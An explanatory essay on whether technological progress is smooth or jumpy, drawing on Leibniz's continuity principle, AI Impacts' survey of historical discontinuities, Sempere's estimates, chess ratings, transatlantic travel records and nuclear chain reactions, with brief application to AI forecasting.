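# Smooth and abrupt progress in technology: when small design changes bring proportionate gains

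## What it means for progress to be smooth

Analysts usually forecast a technology by plotting a metric, such as its record speed, cost or test score, over time and extending the trend line. This makes sense only if the next improvement will resemble the earlier ones. That expectation rests on the smoothness assumption, which is that small changes in a design produce small, roughly proportionate changes in its results. For example, an engine with slightly more displacement should deliver slightly more power. People can see a powerful technology coming if the assumption holds. Otherwise, a developer may make a modest-looking change and get something far stronger than anyone had planned for.

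Leibniz gave the classic exact statement of this intuition in July 1687, in a reply to the French philosopher Nicolas Malebranche (included in *The Shorter Leibniz Texts*). He offered it as a principle for testing supposed laws of nature. As the difference between two cases shrinks below any given amount, the difference between their results must also shrink below any given amount. The slogan "nature does not make jumps", which Linnaeus and Darwin also used, is a short version of the same idea.

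Leibniz applied the principle to René Descartes's rules of collision. Under the first rule, two equal bodies that meet head-on at equal speed both bounce back. Under the second, if one body is even slightly larger, it carries straight on and only the smaller one rebounds. A tiny difference in size therefore changes the larger body's motion from a full rebound to none. Leibniz concluded that the rules had to be wrong, because the larger body should rebound only a little less, and the smaller a little more. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Leibniz’s Philosophy of Physics*, even Descartes's staunchest defenders had already acknowledged the defects of the collision rules by then, but Leibniz's argument showed how one could reject a law without an experiment.

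Leibniz's principle of continuity applies less fully to technology than the slogan suggests. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Leibniz’s Philosophy of Physics* points out that Leibniz thought the principle contingent. A world with jumps was possible, but it would have been worse than ours, so a benevolent God would not have made it. Leibniz also allowed an exception for "composite things", where a little change can have a great effect, as when a spark falls into a store of gunpowder and overturns a city. He thought the explosion still obeyed the general principles, and that nothing like it could happen among simple things. Engines, bridges and computer programs are all composite, so the exception applies to them.

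### Continuity, proportionality, persistence

People who call progress "smooth" may mean any of three things. Let x be a number that describes the design, such as the area of a wing, and let f(x) be the result.

Continuity is Leibniz's claim in modern notation. For every tolerance ε > 0 there is some distance δ > 0 such that

|f(x′) − f(x)| < ε whenever |x′ − x| < δ.

Some change is always small enough to have a small effect. Nothing guarantees that the changes engineers actually make are that small.

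Proportionality is stronger, and closer to what most forecasters have in mind. The effect never exceeds a fixed multiple of the change:

|f(x′) − f(x)| ≤ K · |x′ − x|, with K modest.

Mathematicians call this a Lipschitz condition. K must be modest, because with a large enough K the condition permits very steep climbs. One reasonable way to judge whether K is modest is to compare it with the average slope over the whole range of designs under discussion.

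Persistence concerns time. If y(t) is the metric at time t and r is its past yearly gain, then after h more years

y(t + h) ≈ y(t) + r · h.

If the metric has grown exponentially, y is its logarithm. Proportionate progress is also continuous, but neither property guarantees that a trend will persist, because it can bend or stop without a jump.

Computer chess is an example. The Swedish Chess Computer Association (SSDF) had chess programs play one another and published their Elo ratings. If two players' ratings differ by D points, the stronger one's expected average score is 1/(1 + 10^(−D/400)), so a 100-point lead gives about 64%. The top rating had been rising by about 50 points a year when *Singularity Skepticism 3* (2018), a post from Princeton's Center for Information Technology Policy (CITP), argued that the rise would soon end. On one estimate, DeepMind's program AlphaZero, rated perhaps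 3500, would already score about 36% against a perfect player, which puts it only 100 points behind, or two years of progress. The top SSDF rating rose from 3406 at the end of 2017 to 3573 at the end of 2020, then gained 13 points in the next three years. The forecast was about right, since the earlier rate would have added about 150 points in those three years.

The opposite trouble, a continuous curve that looks like a jump, is easy to construct. Suppose a design parameter x runs from 0 to 10 and the success rate follows the S-curve

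f(x) = 1/(1 + e^(−10(x − 5.5))).

This function is continuous everywhere, but whether observers see a jump depends on how widely spaced the designs are. Suppose developers build only the whole-numbered designs. Design 4 almost never succeeds, design 5 succeeds 0.7% of the time, and design 6 succeeds 99.3% of the time. A forecaster who adds the last gain to the last value expects about 1.3% from design 6. Smaller steps would have removed most of the surprise, because with steps of 0.01 in x, no single step changes the success rate by more than 2.5 percentage points. The steepest slope, K, is 2.5 per unit of x, twenty-five times the average of 0.1 across the range, so the gains are not proportionate to the design changes in any useful sense.

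### From the design to its effect in the world

"The result" of a design is itself ambiguous. Between a change on the drawing board and a change in society lie at least these links:

design → technical performance → success at a task → effect in the world

A technology can improve smoothly while its effects change abruptly. The research group AI Impacts' *Likelihood of discontinuous progress around the development of AGI* (artificial general intelligence, or AI that matches people across the board) gives the example of boats. Boats may improve continuously, but at some point a few extra miles of range let people settle an island that earlier boats could not reach.

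Chess shows the same thing less starkly. According to AI Impacts' *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in chess*, the best machine rating passed the best human rating in 2006, around 49 years after programs played at beginner level. The top program on the SSDF list was rated 2808 at the end of 2005 and 2902 a year later, while Garry Kasparov, the top-rated human, was rated 2851. The top-rated player changed from a human to a machine within a year, but by the Elo formula, the machine's expected score against Kasparov rose only from 44% to 57%.

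There is a decent argument that jumps become less likely further along the chain. AI Impacts imagines guns that become a hundred times more useful once their bullets pass 500 metres per second, at a time when bullets from existing guns reach only 100. Manufacturers would then pay up to nearly a hundred times more to build the faster gun, so the speed of guns might leap while value for money barely moved. AI Impacts calls the argument theoretical and does not know how well supported it is, but finds some support in nuclear weapons, which were a jump in explosive power per unit of mass but not obviously in cost-effectiveness.

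Slopes multiply along the chain, so several moderately steep links can produce a large overall effect. If each link triples a percentage change, three links turn a 1% change in the design into a change of roughly 27% at the far end. A flat link does the reverse, so even a large improvement in performance may change nothing that anyone cares about.

A claim of smooth progress has to specify its metric. AI Impacts' *Methodology for discontinuous progress investigation* lists eight possible metrics for the cotton gin, including cotton cleaned per minute under perfect conditions, cotton cleaned per worker per day, the cost of the product and the number of injured workers. These eight need not all change together.

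### Smooth in the design, or smooth over the years

Most published trend lines plot a metric against calendar time, but the smoothness assumption is about how the metric changes with design. The two curves have different shapes whenever the design changes at an uneven or accelerating pace. By the chain rule, the yearly gain in the metric is the slope of f multiplied by the yearly change in x, so either factor can produce a straight line, a bend or a jump in the trend.

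Suppose each doubling of computing power adds 60 points to a chess program's rating, and computing power doubles every two years. The rating then rises by a steady 30 points a year. This requires exponential growth in computing power, since gaining 600 points over twenty years takes about a thousand times as much. If doublings start to take four years, the yearly gain halves to 15 points, even though each doubling still adds 60.

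*The Importance of (Exponentially More)* (2022) examined computer chess, Go, protein folding, weather prediction and oil exploration, and found that designers had spent heavily to increase computing power faster than hardware improved. The paper credits much of the progress to Moore's Law, the exponential improvement of computer chips, and warns that further gains are becoming economically tenuous as it breaks down. A forecaster who sees only the trend over time cannot tell that it depends on this spending.

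### Measuring a jump

A discontinuity is an advance that puts a metric well above its extrapolated trend. AI Impacts measures its size in years:

size = (new value − value the trend predicted for that date) ÷ earlier yearly gain.

In a worked example from AI Impacts, a metric stood at 600 units five years ago and had been rising by 2 units a year, so the trend predicts 610 today. A new invention reaches 800, which is 190 units above the trend. At the previous rate, that is 95 years of progress, so the discontinuity is 95 years. AI Impacts calls discontinuities of at least ten years "substantial" and those of at least a hundred years "large". It later used these cut-offs in a survey of historical trends. Because the measure subtracts expected progress, a metric that stands still for a century and then makes all of that century's expected progress in a day has a discontinuity of zero, which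 may seem odd.

A small jump in the chess ratings shows how the size of a jump is calculated and how much judgment that involves. The top SSDF rating rose from 1631 at the end of 1984 to 2935 at the end of 2007, an average of 57 points a year. A year later the leader, Deep Rybka 3, was rated 3238. That gain of 303 points equals 5.3 years of progress at the earlier rate, or 4.3 years above trend after subtracting the year that had passed. This difference probably explains why AI Impacts has published two figures. Its page on AGI dates the jump to 2007 and puts it at a bit over five years, while its *Historic trends in chess AI* dates it to 2008 and puts it at four.

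Some of the gain came from new test machines. AI Impacts notes that the average program on the list gained 120 points at that time, which suggests that the other 183 came from the better program. The longer trend includes gains from earlier hardware upgrades, so a fairer comparison for those 183 points is the period from 2001 to 2007, when the leaders all ran on the same type of machine and gained 38 points a year. At that rate, 183 points are 4.9 years of progress, or 3.9 years above trend. Both calculations put the gain about four years above trend, well short of the ten-year cut-off.

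A jump differs from a change of slope, which is a lasting change in the rate of progress. The chess jump did not lead to a faster trend. Ratings stalled afterwards, and by the end of 2012 the lead was almost gone, with an actual rating of 3221 against 3218 on the old trend extended from 2007. Land speed records did change slope. According to AI Impacts' *Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015), they had been rising by 1.8 miles per hour a year, and the rate rose to 164 shortly after the first jet-propelled vehicle. Measured against a single straight line through all the records, no advance amounts to a ten-year discontinuity. A change of slope matters more than a jump to anyone planning a decade ahead, but it is hard to recognise at first because one high point could be either a jump or the start of a faster trend. AI Impacts generally waits for a second surprise in a row before it starts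 a new trend.

A metric's first step above zero needs separate treatment. The number of Xootr scooters in the world was zero until the first day of production, so the formula divides by an earlier yearly gain of zero and gives an infinite but unimportant discontinuity. AI Impacts sets such cases aside and argues that an important first step would also show up in some broader metric with a history, such as the ability to turn resources into profit. That seems right for scooters, but it is less reassuring where nobody has kept records of the broader metric.

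### The same terms in AI

Much of the current argument about smoothness concerns language models, which are programs that take a stretch of text and assign a probability to each possible next word or word fragment. A model's behaviour depends on adjustable numbers, often billions of them, and training adjusts these numbers on large amounts of text until the predictions improve. Training loss is the average prediction error that training reduces, usually measured as the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to the word that came next. With natural logarithms, a probability of 50% gives a loss of 0.69 and a probability of 90% gives a loss of 0.11.

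The computing power for training is the total number of arithmetic operations used in training. Developers can increase it by using more chips or training for longer. A benchmark is a fixed set of questions or tasks with a rule for scoring the answers.

Computing power can be treated as part of an AI model's design, training loss as a measure of its technical performance, and a benchmark score as a measure of its success at tasks. The model's effects on a company's output or a country's security follow from its success at tasks. Training loss can fall steadily while a benchmark score stays near zero and then rises sharply, which is the pattern behind the disputed "emergent abilities" of larger models.

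## Why smooth progress is the default, and how often history breaks it

People expect smooth progress for two main reasons. A complex product has many parts, so a leap in one part barely improves the whole. And when many people can profit from an improvement, someone usually sells a slightly worse version first. Both reasons depend on conditions that sometimes fail. Surveys of historical trends give a rough idea of how often large jumps happen.

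### Averaging over many parts

Suppose a product's performance P is the geometric mean of the quality q of its 100 parts:

P = (q₁ · q₂ · … · q₁₀₀)^(1/100)

If engineers double the quality of one part, they multiply P by 2^(1/100), or about 1.007. The product improves by 0.7%.

Now suppose that each part has a 5% chance of doubling in any year and otherwise stays the same. A metric that tracks one part will stay flat for about 20 years on average and then make 20 years' worth of progress at once. P grows much more steadily. Five parts double in an average year, which raises P by 3.5%. It rises by 2.1% in a poor year with three doublings and by 5% in a good year with seven. For P to make ten years' progress in one year, 50 of the 100 parts would have to double in that year, which practically never happens by chance.

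The argument assumes that performance depends on many parts, that no part carries much of the weight, and that the parts improve for separate reasons. The last assumption is the easiest to overlook. If one new alloy doubles the quality of every part, P doubles too, however many parts there are. Even a weak common cause matters. Let σ be the standard deviation of each part's yearly gain (in logarithms), let ρ be the correlation between any two parts, and let n be the number of parts. The standard deviation for the whole product is then

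σ · √(1/n + ρ(1 − 1/n)).

With 100 unrelated parts, this is 0.1σ. With a correlation of 0.1 between parts, it is 0.33σ, and adding more parts cannot bring it below about 0.32σ.

Averaging also can't smooth out jumps when the metric tracks a single part. Records have a related problem because they reflect the best design, not the average one. Katja Grace (2020), in *Discontinuous progress in history*, gives the example of altitude. Suppose the record for rockets rises steadily, while the record for everything else starts higher but rises more slowly. The overall record suddenly starts rising faster when rockets take the lead, although neither trend has a jump.

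Grace leaves open whether metrics that depend on more parts are smoother. If they are, the energy density of fuel should be jumpier than the power of engines, and engine power jumpier than the speed of cars. Grace finds this intuitive, but points out that the eight trends closest to basic physics in AI Impacts' historical survey were not especially jumpy. Eight trends are too few to decide the question, but they are a reason not to rely too heavily on the averaging argument.

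### A slightly worse version usually comes first

In *Arguments about fast takeoff* (2018), the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano used an economic argument to predict that weaker AI systems would transform the world before anyone built a very powerful one. The same reasoning applies to most technologies. Its premises are that a worse version of something is easier to build and would have almost as big an impact. So if many people are trying to profit, one of them should build the worse version before anyone builds the better one. The better version then replaces something nearly as good. Christiano thinks the argument has "a great historical track record".

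AI Impacts gives the example of a company that writes a better audio player. The company can copy it to millions of machines at almost no cost, but each of those machines already has a slightly worse player, so the gain is small and people adopt the new one gradually.

Penicillin seems to fit the pattern too, despite its reputation as a breakthrough. AI Impacts found no discontinuity in American syphilis cases or deaths equal to even ten years of progress at the earlier rate. Deaths fell fastest slightly before doctors could plausibly have used penicillin widely. The previous drug was already nicknamed a "magic bullet". According to Grace, penicillin does not appear to have been much more effective than that drug when patients actually took the drugs, but it was far less terrible to take.

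Christiano's argument implies that a worse version comes before the better one, but how long before depends on what each costs. If the money available to developers grows by 30% a year and the worse version costs half as much as the better one, developers can afford it 2.6 years earlier. If it costs 95% as much, they can afford it only about ten weeks earlier, and few customers will have heard of it before the better one comes out. The premise about impact can also fail, because a slightly worse version is sometimes useless.

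Neglected goals are a clear exception to smooth progress. Scott Alexander's *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds* (2022) describes an imaginary company that makes brilliant products for years but sells almost none because it has no sales department. When the chief executive finally sets one up, sales jump from near zero to millions overnight. Such a jump is possible only because nobody at the company had been trying to make money.

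The Paris Gun may be a real case. In 1918 the German army used this enormous gun to shell Paris from 75 miles away. Its shells climbed to about 42 kilometres, which AI Impacts counts as 227 years of progress in the altitude reached by human-made objects. It was a poor weapon by ordinary standards, with a small payload, a barrel that needed frequent replacement, and only enough accuracy to hit a city. Grace suggests that such a gun may have been feasible for some time, but that nobody had found it worth building until Germany wanted to frighten Parisians. Altitude was a side effect of range, so nobody had been competing to raise that record each year.

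The argument also fails when people learn of a possibility only once it is easy to achieve. Below a certain temperature, a superconductor carries electricity with no resistance. Physicists discovered the first one, mercury, in 1911, and it had to be colder than 4.2 kelvins (degrees above absolute zero). Over the following decades, the record temperature rose by about 0.41 kelvins a year. Physicists thought a 1957 theory ruled out superconductors above about 30 kelvins. But in 1986 researchers found a ceramic that worked at around that temperature, and in 1987 a related material, YBa₂Cu₃O₇, worked at over 90. That put the record 140 years ahead of its trend. Nobody had found a 60-kelvin superconductor in between, presumably because hardly anyone had thought to look among ceramics.

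Nuclear weapons, which Christiano calls the biggest exception, had a similar history. They were already worth a huge project by the time anyone understood that they were possible. According to AI Impacts' *What's up with nuclear weapons?*, they also drew on a source that typically stores about a hundred thousand times more energy per kilogram than chemical fuels.

### The AI Impacts survey

AI Impacts began its historical survey to get a base rate for sudden progress in AI. The researchers collected possible discontinuities from their own knowledge, online searches and outside suggestions, some prompted by a bounty. For each one, they looked for a metric with historical data. They then compared each data point with the earlier trend, extended as a straight line or an exponential curve.

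Besides the hundred-year cut-off for "large" discontinuities, the survey had a subjective test for "robust" ones, which had to fall clearly outside any plausible continuation of the trend. This test excludes most of the cases. In 1943, for example, argon flashes put the record for artificial light intensity roughly 1,000 years ahead of its trend, but the researchers did not count this as robust. The number of books produced in western Europe was sometimes a century ahead of its trend, which is not very surprising when the data points are 50 or 100 years apart.

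AI Impacts studied 38 trends in about 21 areas of technology, according to its main page, though Grace's post gives the number of trends as both 37 and 38. These trends contained 88 discontinuities of ten years or more, of which 39 were large, 20 were robust and 14 were both. Only ten events account for those 14, because some events caused jumps in several trends at once.

| Event | Year | Metric | Years ahead of trend |
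|---|---|---|---|
| Pyramid of Djoser | about 2650 BC | height of tallest structure | over 1,000 |
| SS Great Eastern | 1858 | ship size | about 400 |
| First transatlantic telegraph cable | 1858 | speed of a short message across the Atlantic | 2,085 |
| Second transatlantic telegraph cable | 1866 | speed of a short message across the Atlantic | 1,335 |
| Paris Gun | 1918 | altitude | 227 |
| First non-stop transatlantic flight | 1919 | speed of a military payload across the Atlantic | 351 |
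| George Washington Bridge | 1931 | longest bridge span | over 100 |
| Nuclear weapons | 1945 | explosive power per unit of weight | about 7,000 |
| Intercontinental ballistic missile | 1957 | speed of a military payload across the Atlantic | about 500 |
| YBa₂Cu₃O₇ | 1987 | warmest superconductor | 140 |

The pyramids brought the most extreme change of pace. According to Grace, the tallest structures took seven thousand years to grow from 5 metres to 13. The Pyramid of Djoser then reached 62.5 metres, and within about a century four more pyramids had each broken the record, raising it to 146.5 metres. No taller structure followed for nearly four thousand years, until Lincoln Cathedral in 1311. The starting figures are uncertain. The 13 metres is the height of the Anu Ziggurat in Mesopotamia without the temple on top, which Grace thinks may have been about as tall again, though probably not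 tall enough to change the conclusion.

The discontinuity of two thousand years for the telegraph cables applies to messages of 140 characters, a narrower metric than the cables' fame suggests. Before 1858, a message from New York to London took over a week by ship. The first cable worked for about a month and needed 16 hours to send 98 words, so a ship was still faster for any message longer than about 1,400 words.

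The second working cable came eight years later, mainly because the project lacked support after the first one failed. The American businessman Cyrus West Field led all five attempts, put in much of his own money and kept founding new companies. Grace thinks his persistence may have shifted the date by years but had little effect on the size of the jump.

Of the 38 trends, 12 (32%) had at least one large, robust discontinuity. These jumps made up 1.4% of new data points but about 14% of all progress. Their rate, averaged across the individual trends, was about 0.1% per year. AI Impacts also pooled all the years of all the trends and got about 0.02%, but thousands of early years with poor data lower that figure.

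These rates are loose upper bounds for technology in general, because AI Impacts picked trends that looked likely to contain jumps. But it examined several trends for only part of their history, so it may have missed some jumps. Some of the data are also unreliable. For example, Grace puts the altitude record before the Paris Gun at about one mile, but AI Impacts' own table lists a balloon at 7,280 metres, or four and a half miles, in 1803. Grace expects that more work might change one or two of the ten events and would be surprised if it added or removed more than three.

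AI Impacts' page on AGI called the base rate of large discontinuities "extremely low" when the group had verified around five jumps of more than ten years' progress. After the larger survey, Grace concluded that discontinuities were more common than she had thought, "though still not that common".

### Where the jumps occurred

Discontinuities were much more common in some kinds of metric than in others. AI Impacts uses "product feature" for a desirable characteristic of a usable product that does not come close to capturing the product's purpose, such as the size of a ship. The 16 product features averaged 4.6 discontinuities each, counting every jump of ten years or more, whether or not it was robust. Six other metrics, such as the amount of cotton one person can clean in a day, came closer to measuring how well a product does its job. They averaged 0.3 discontinuities each, none of them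 large.

Both arguments for smoothness predict this pattern. Overall performance averages over many features, and it is closer to what customers pay for. The survey cannot separate the two explanations, and the way AI Impacts found its cases may exaggerate the difference. A sudden leap in height or size is easy to notice, so people may be better at suggesting product features that jumped.

Jumps also tended to come with lasting changes in the rate of progress. Grace counted 15 trends with at least one sharp change of slope, and in 14 of them such a change coincided with a discontinuity, though Grace calls this a quick observation that needs checking. Part of the link is probably arithmetic, because a steeper slope can itself produce a discontinuity. In 1956 the Fairey Delta 2, a British jet, set an airspeed record 19 years ahead of trend, and the rate of progress rose from 16 to 129 miles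 per hour a year. Two years at the new rate bring about as much progress as 16 years at the old one, so two records set two years apart would show a discontinuity of about 14 years.

The figure of 14 out of 15 measures how often a change of slope came with a jump, so it does not tell a forecaster who has just seen a jump how often faster progress follows. Of the 20 trends with any discontinuity, at least 14 had one that came with a change of slope, which is encouraging. But those 20 trends had 88 discontinuities in total, and AI Impacts does not report how many led to a faster trend.

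Trends with an uneven history were also more likely to have discontinuities. In ten trends, the researchers had to switch between linear and exponential extrapolation as the data came in, and all ten had discontinuities. The 20 trends that kept one shape throughout were about half as likely to have any. Most discontinuities came after 1800, perhaps only because later records are better, and the rate has not obviously increased since then. Seven of the nine robust discontinuities since 1900 had happened by 1960.

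A technology's fame was a poor guide to whether it broke the previous trend. Eli Whitney's cotton gin of 1793 is known for transforming the cotton industry. From noisy data, AI Impacts estimates that it was 10 to 25 years ahead of the previous trend in cotton cleaned per person per day, but American cotton production seems to have grown as steeply before the gin as after it. The performance of particle accelerators and the capacity of transatlantic cables grew enormously without ever jumping ten years ahead of trend.

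### How the choice of curve changes the size of a jump

The SS Great Eastern, a steamship designed by Isambard Kingdom Brunel, weighed about five times as much as any earlier ship. AI Impacts had no long record of the world's largest ships, so it used the Royal Navy's largest ships instead. This substitute seems reasonable, because three years before the Great Eastern, the world's biggest ship was only about 4% larger than those warships. Assuming linear or exponential growth, a ship the size of the Great Eastern would have been expected about 400 years later.

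The growth of warships had been speeding up, however, and a hyperbola fitted it better:

y(t) = C/(T − t)

Here y is the size of the ship, C is a constant, and T is the date at which the curve reaches infinity. For the Royal Navy, T fell in the late 1860s. On this curve, a ship that is R times the expected size at time t is ahead by

(T − t) · (1 − 1/R) years.

The lead cannot exceed T − t, however large R is. If T is 13 years away, a ship five times the expected size is about 10 years ahead, and a ship a hundred times the expected size is 12.9 years ahead. In AI Impacts' own fits, the Great Eastern was 11 or 13 years ahead, depending on the measure of size. The Royal Navy's tonnage record had eleven discontinuities of ten years or more on the usual extrapolation and none on the hyperbola.

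Neither answer seems quite fair. The figure of 400 years ignores an acceleration already visible in the data. The figure of 11 to 13 years relies on a trend that was about to break down, because it implied that ships would become infinitely large in the 1860s. By many measures, it apparently took forty years for anyone to build a ship larger than the Great Eastern. The Great Eastern never filled its cargo holds, ran at a loss for years, and was too big for the usual repair docks when it hit a rock. Its most useful work was laying the second telegraph cable.

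*Discontinuous progress in technological trends*, by the forecasting researcher Nuño Sempere, gives yet another figure, 41 years. Sempere compared ships by length and counted the years until another ship beat the Great Eastern in 1899. This measures how long the rest of the industry took to catch up, rather than how many years of progress at the earlier rate the ship represented.

Sempere also looked at the record time for travelling around the world, where the size of the jump again depends on how one extrapolates the trend. Yuri Gagarin's orbit in 1961 was one year ahead of trend if one extends the record times in a straight line, but 27.5 years ahead if one extends their logarithms, which treats every halving of the time as equal progress. The logarithm makes more sense here because the straight line would eventually predict negative travel times.

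### Sempere's broader sample

AI Impacts went looking for jumps, so its survey could not show how common they are among technologies in general. Sempere tried to estimate this in *A prior for technological discontinuities*. He took 50 technologies from a Wikipedia list on the history of technology, whose editors most likely had not been thinking about discontinuities. After reading about each one, mostly on Wikipedia, he judged that 19 had a discontinuity, 13 might have had one and 18 probably had not. He called 12 of the 19 "big" (24% of the sample), including printing, aviation and radar.

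This method covers technologies that nobody has good numbers for, but it relies on one person's impressions. Sempere suspected that his interest in the subject might make him see too many jumps. He guessed that about a third of the 12 would pass AI Impacts' test for "large and robust", which leaves 4 of the 50, or 8%. He also thought the test was too strict, since it excludes the fall in book prices after the invention of printing. AI Impacts excluded that fall because book prices had apparently dropped by a similar amount not long before, when paper replaced parchment, so a second drop did not stand out in such a short record.

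Readers disputed the classification from both sides. One argued that almost anything looks continuous to someone with enough archives and hindsight, and asked whether progress in large ships had seemed continuous to the Aztecs. Sempere replied that he had not been explaining jumps away. Radar, for example, went through several versions during the Second World War, each a bit less bad than the last, but he still counted it as a jump because progress was so fast and German submarines became much less effective.

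Another reader, who had worked on the AI Impacts survey, compared its results with Sempere's for the eight of his 50 technologies that AI Impacts had investigated. Sempere had rated seven of them as plausibly big discontinuities, and AI Impacts had found three to be discontinuous, all large and robust. If the same share holds for Sempere's 12 big cases, about five would prove to be discontinuities, or 10% of the sample. That is close to his own guess, though the estimate is based on only a few cases. The reader also pointed out that a broad category such as robotics contains many technologies, so it may well include a jump even if jumps are rare.

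Sempere compared broad fields with narrow ones. Big discontinuities appeared in 24% of each group, and medium ones in 29% of the broad fields and 10% of the narrow ones. If averaging were the main influence on how smoothly a field progresses, the broad fields should have had fewer discontinuities. Sempere's judgments are too rough to count against the averaging argument, but they do not support it either.

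Sempere estimated a yearly rate from how long each technology took to make its first big jump, counting from 1750 or the technology's beginning, whichever was later. Excluding printing, the average was 88 years, or roughly a 1% chance per year for a technology that jumps at some point. If about 10% of technologies have a large, robust discontinuity, the overall rate is about 0.1% a year.

This matches AI Impacts' figure, but the agreement is weaker evidence than it seems, because Sempere's rate depends on his guess about how many jumps are robust and on waiting times that leave out every technology that never jumped. For AI, he raised the chance of a large, robust discontinuity to roughly 30%, at perhaps 2% a year if it happens at all, and admitted that he had no principled way to make this adjustment.

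### Turning the surveys into a base rate

A rate of 0.1% a year is about 1% per decade for a single trend, which is easy to ignore. Someone who follows many trends should expect a jump in one of them much more often. If 20 trends are independent, the chance of at least one large, robust discontinuity within a decade is

1 − 0.99²⁰ ≈ 18%.

The answer depends heavily on the rate. AI Impacts' pooled figure of 0.02% a year gives about 4%, while the average of 0.2% a year for trends that had at least one such jump gives 33%. Including smaller jumps would raise these figures. Of every 20 robust discontinuities of ten years or more in the survey, 14 were large, and scaling up the 1% by 20/14 raises the 18% to about 25%.

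Independence is often a poor assumption, because one new material or method can move many metrics together. In the extreme case where all 20 trends always jump at the same time, the chance of seeing any jump in a decade falls back to 1%, but the expected number of jumps is still 0.2, the same as under independence. A forecaster who assumes independence will therefore expect too many jumps in single trends and too few across many trends at once.

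The yearly rate also understates the chance that a particular milestone, such as the first ship above a certain size, will be reached in a jump. If a metric climbs from 0 to 100 over a thousand years and jumps 14 of those points in a single year, a randomly chosen year has a 0.1% chance of containing the jump, but a randomly chosen milestone between 0 and 100 has a 14% chance of falling inside it. AI Impacts found averages of roughly these sizes. Among trends with at least one large, robust discontinuity, such jumps accounted for 38% of progress.

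## How a small design change can have a large effect

Large jumps are rare, but their base rate is the same for every technology it covers. To judge whether a particular technology might jump, a forecaster needs to know how a small change in its design could have a large effect. The change may carry the technology past a minimum requirement, make a process self-sustaining, expose an instability, or disrupt many interdependent parts. Clear warning signs preceded some historical jumps of these kinds, though usually not in the trend line people were watching.

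### A minimum requirement on a different dimension

Transatlantic steamships got gradually faster for about eighty years. A crossing took eight or nine days in the 1860s, and the liner Mauretania made it in 4.5 days in 1907, according to The Geography of Transport Systems' *Liner Transatlantic Crossing Times, 1833 – 1952*. In June 1919 John Alcock and Arthur Brown flew across nonstop in about 16 hours. AI Impacts' *Historic trends in transatlantic passenger travel* puts their speed at 106 knots (nautical miles per hour), about four times that of the fastest liners.

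Grace points out that the Wright Flyer could already reach about 30 miles per hour in 1903, a speed the record-holding liner averaged in 1909. If the Flyer had been able to cross the ocean at that speed, it would have been only six years ahead of the ships. But a non-stop crossing takes about 1,600 miles of range, and the first aeroplanes flew a few hundred feet, so every gain in aircraft speed over the next 16 years left the Atlantic record unchanged.

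Let s(t) be the speed of the fastest ship at time t, v(t) the speed of aircraft and R(t) their range in miles. The record is then

s(t) while R(t) < 1,600, and the larger of s(t) and v(t) once R(t) ≥ 1,600.

Even if all three curves are smooth, the record will jump if v is well above s when aircraft meet the range requirement. For example, an aircraft that runs out of fuel after 1,590 miles doesn't change the record, but a slightly larger tank would let it beat the fastest ship by 80 knots.

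The wait for enough range also made the jump in speed larger. Between 1903 and 1919, aircraft gained roughly 5 knots a year, while ships gained a little under a quarter of a knot a year. Each extra year of waiting therefore added about 20 years of shipbuilding progress to the jump.

People at the time expected this jump. The *Daily Mail*, a British newspaper, had offered a large prize for the flight, and several teams were preparing for it as soon as the war ended. Anyone who followed the range and speed of aircraft could have estimated both the date and the size of the jump, but someone who followed only the Blue Riband, the title held by the fastest liner, would have expected speed to rise by another fraction of a knot.

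Despite the jump in the record, most passengers kept taking ships until the 1950s because air travel was not yet cheap, comfortable and reliable enough. A converted bomber counted toward the record because AI Impacts includes any vehicle that could very probably have delivered a living person.

Intercontinental missiles repeated the pattern, with the difference that their range depends directly on their speed. A ballistic missile has no power for most of its flight, so it follows the path of a thrown ball. If one ignores air resistance and the curvature of the Earth, a missile launched at 45 degrees with speed v lands at a distance

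R = v²/g,

where g is the acceleration of gravity, 9.8 metres per second squared. Its horizontal speed is √(gR/2). For a distance of 1,600 miles this comes to about 6,900 knots, close to the 7,000 that Grace gives for the shortest Atlantic crossing. A slower missile falls into the sea. The first missile to cross the Atlantic therefore had to be many times faster than any aircraft that had done so.

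The Soviet R-7 missile had its first successful test in August 1957. AI Impacts' *Historic trends in long-range military payload delivery* estimates its speed at around 10,000 knots, which accounts for the 500-year jump in the survey. The speed is uncertain, but this hardly affects the conclusion, because the missile would have had to travel at under 2,314 knots to be less than a hundred years ahead of trend, and at that speed it would have landed within 300 kilometres. The shortest time for sending a weapon from Moscow to New York fell from about 14 hours to 24 minutes.

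Grace argues that someone watching both trends could plausibly have predicted this jump, because rockets were gaining speed faster than aircraft and the speed needed for an ocean crossing was known. The jump was not inevitable, since the missile would have made little difference to the record if aircraft had reached such speeds first. Grace's argument also benefits from hindsight, and a forecaster in 1945 would first have had to think of plotting rockets and aircraft on the same chart.

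### A process that sustains itself

When a neutron splits a uranium atom, the atom releases more neutrons, which may split further atoms. The University of Idaho's *Neutron multiplication factor* defines k as the number of neutrons in one generation divided by the number in the generation before. If a reaction starts with N₀ neutrons, then after n generations it has

N = N₀ · kⁿ.

Starting with 1,000 neutrons, values of k just below and just above 1 give these results:

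| k | After 1 generation | After 100 generations | After 1,000 generations |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | 990 | 366 | 0.04 |
| 1.00 | 1,000 | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| 1.01 | 1,010 | 2,705 | about 21 million |

A 2% difference in k makes a 2% difference to the next generation. Solely because this effect repeats every generation, the difference grows to a factor of seven after 100 generations and nearly 500 million after 1,000.

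A larger uranium assembly has a higher k because neutrons originate throughout its volume but escape through its surface. Doubling the radius of a sphere multiplies its volume by eight and its surface area by four, so a smaller share of the neutrons escapes. The critical mass is the amount of material at which k reaches 1. It depends on the material's shape, density and purity and on what surrounds it.

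The physicist Enrico Fermi and his colleagues had to approach this point carefully in 1942, when they built the first nuclear reactor in a squash court at the University of Chicago. They stacked graphite bricks in layers, many of them holding lumps of uranium, and needed to know in advance which layer would bring k to 1. A simple model shows how they could. Below the critical size, stray neutrons keep starting chains that die out. If s stray neutrons join in each generation, the total settles at

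s/(1 − k),

which is 10s at k = 0.9, 100s at k = 0.99 and 1,000s at k = 0.999. The neutron count therefore shoots up as k approaches 1, and its curve is hard to extrapolate. Its reciprocal is proportional to 1 − k and falls steadily to zero.

Fermi's team used a version of this reciprocal, adjusted for the size of the pile. According to the US government's *Atomic Energy for Military Purposes (The Smyth Report)*, they left a piece of indium foil near the centre each night, measured its radioactivity in the morning, and plotted the result against the number of layers. The points fell along a straight line that would reach zero at the critical layer. The US Department of Energy's *The First Reactor* (1982) reports that Fermi could predict the critical point "almost to the exact brick" days before the pile was finished.

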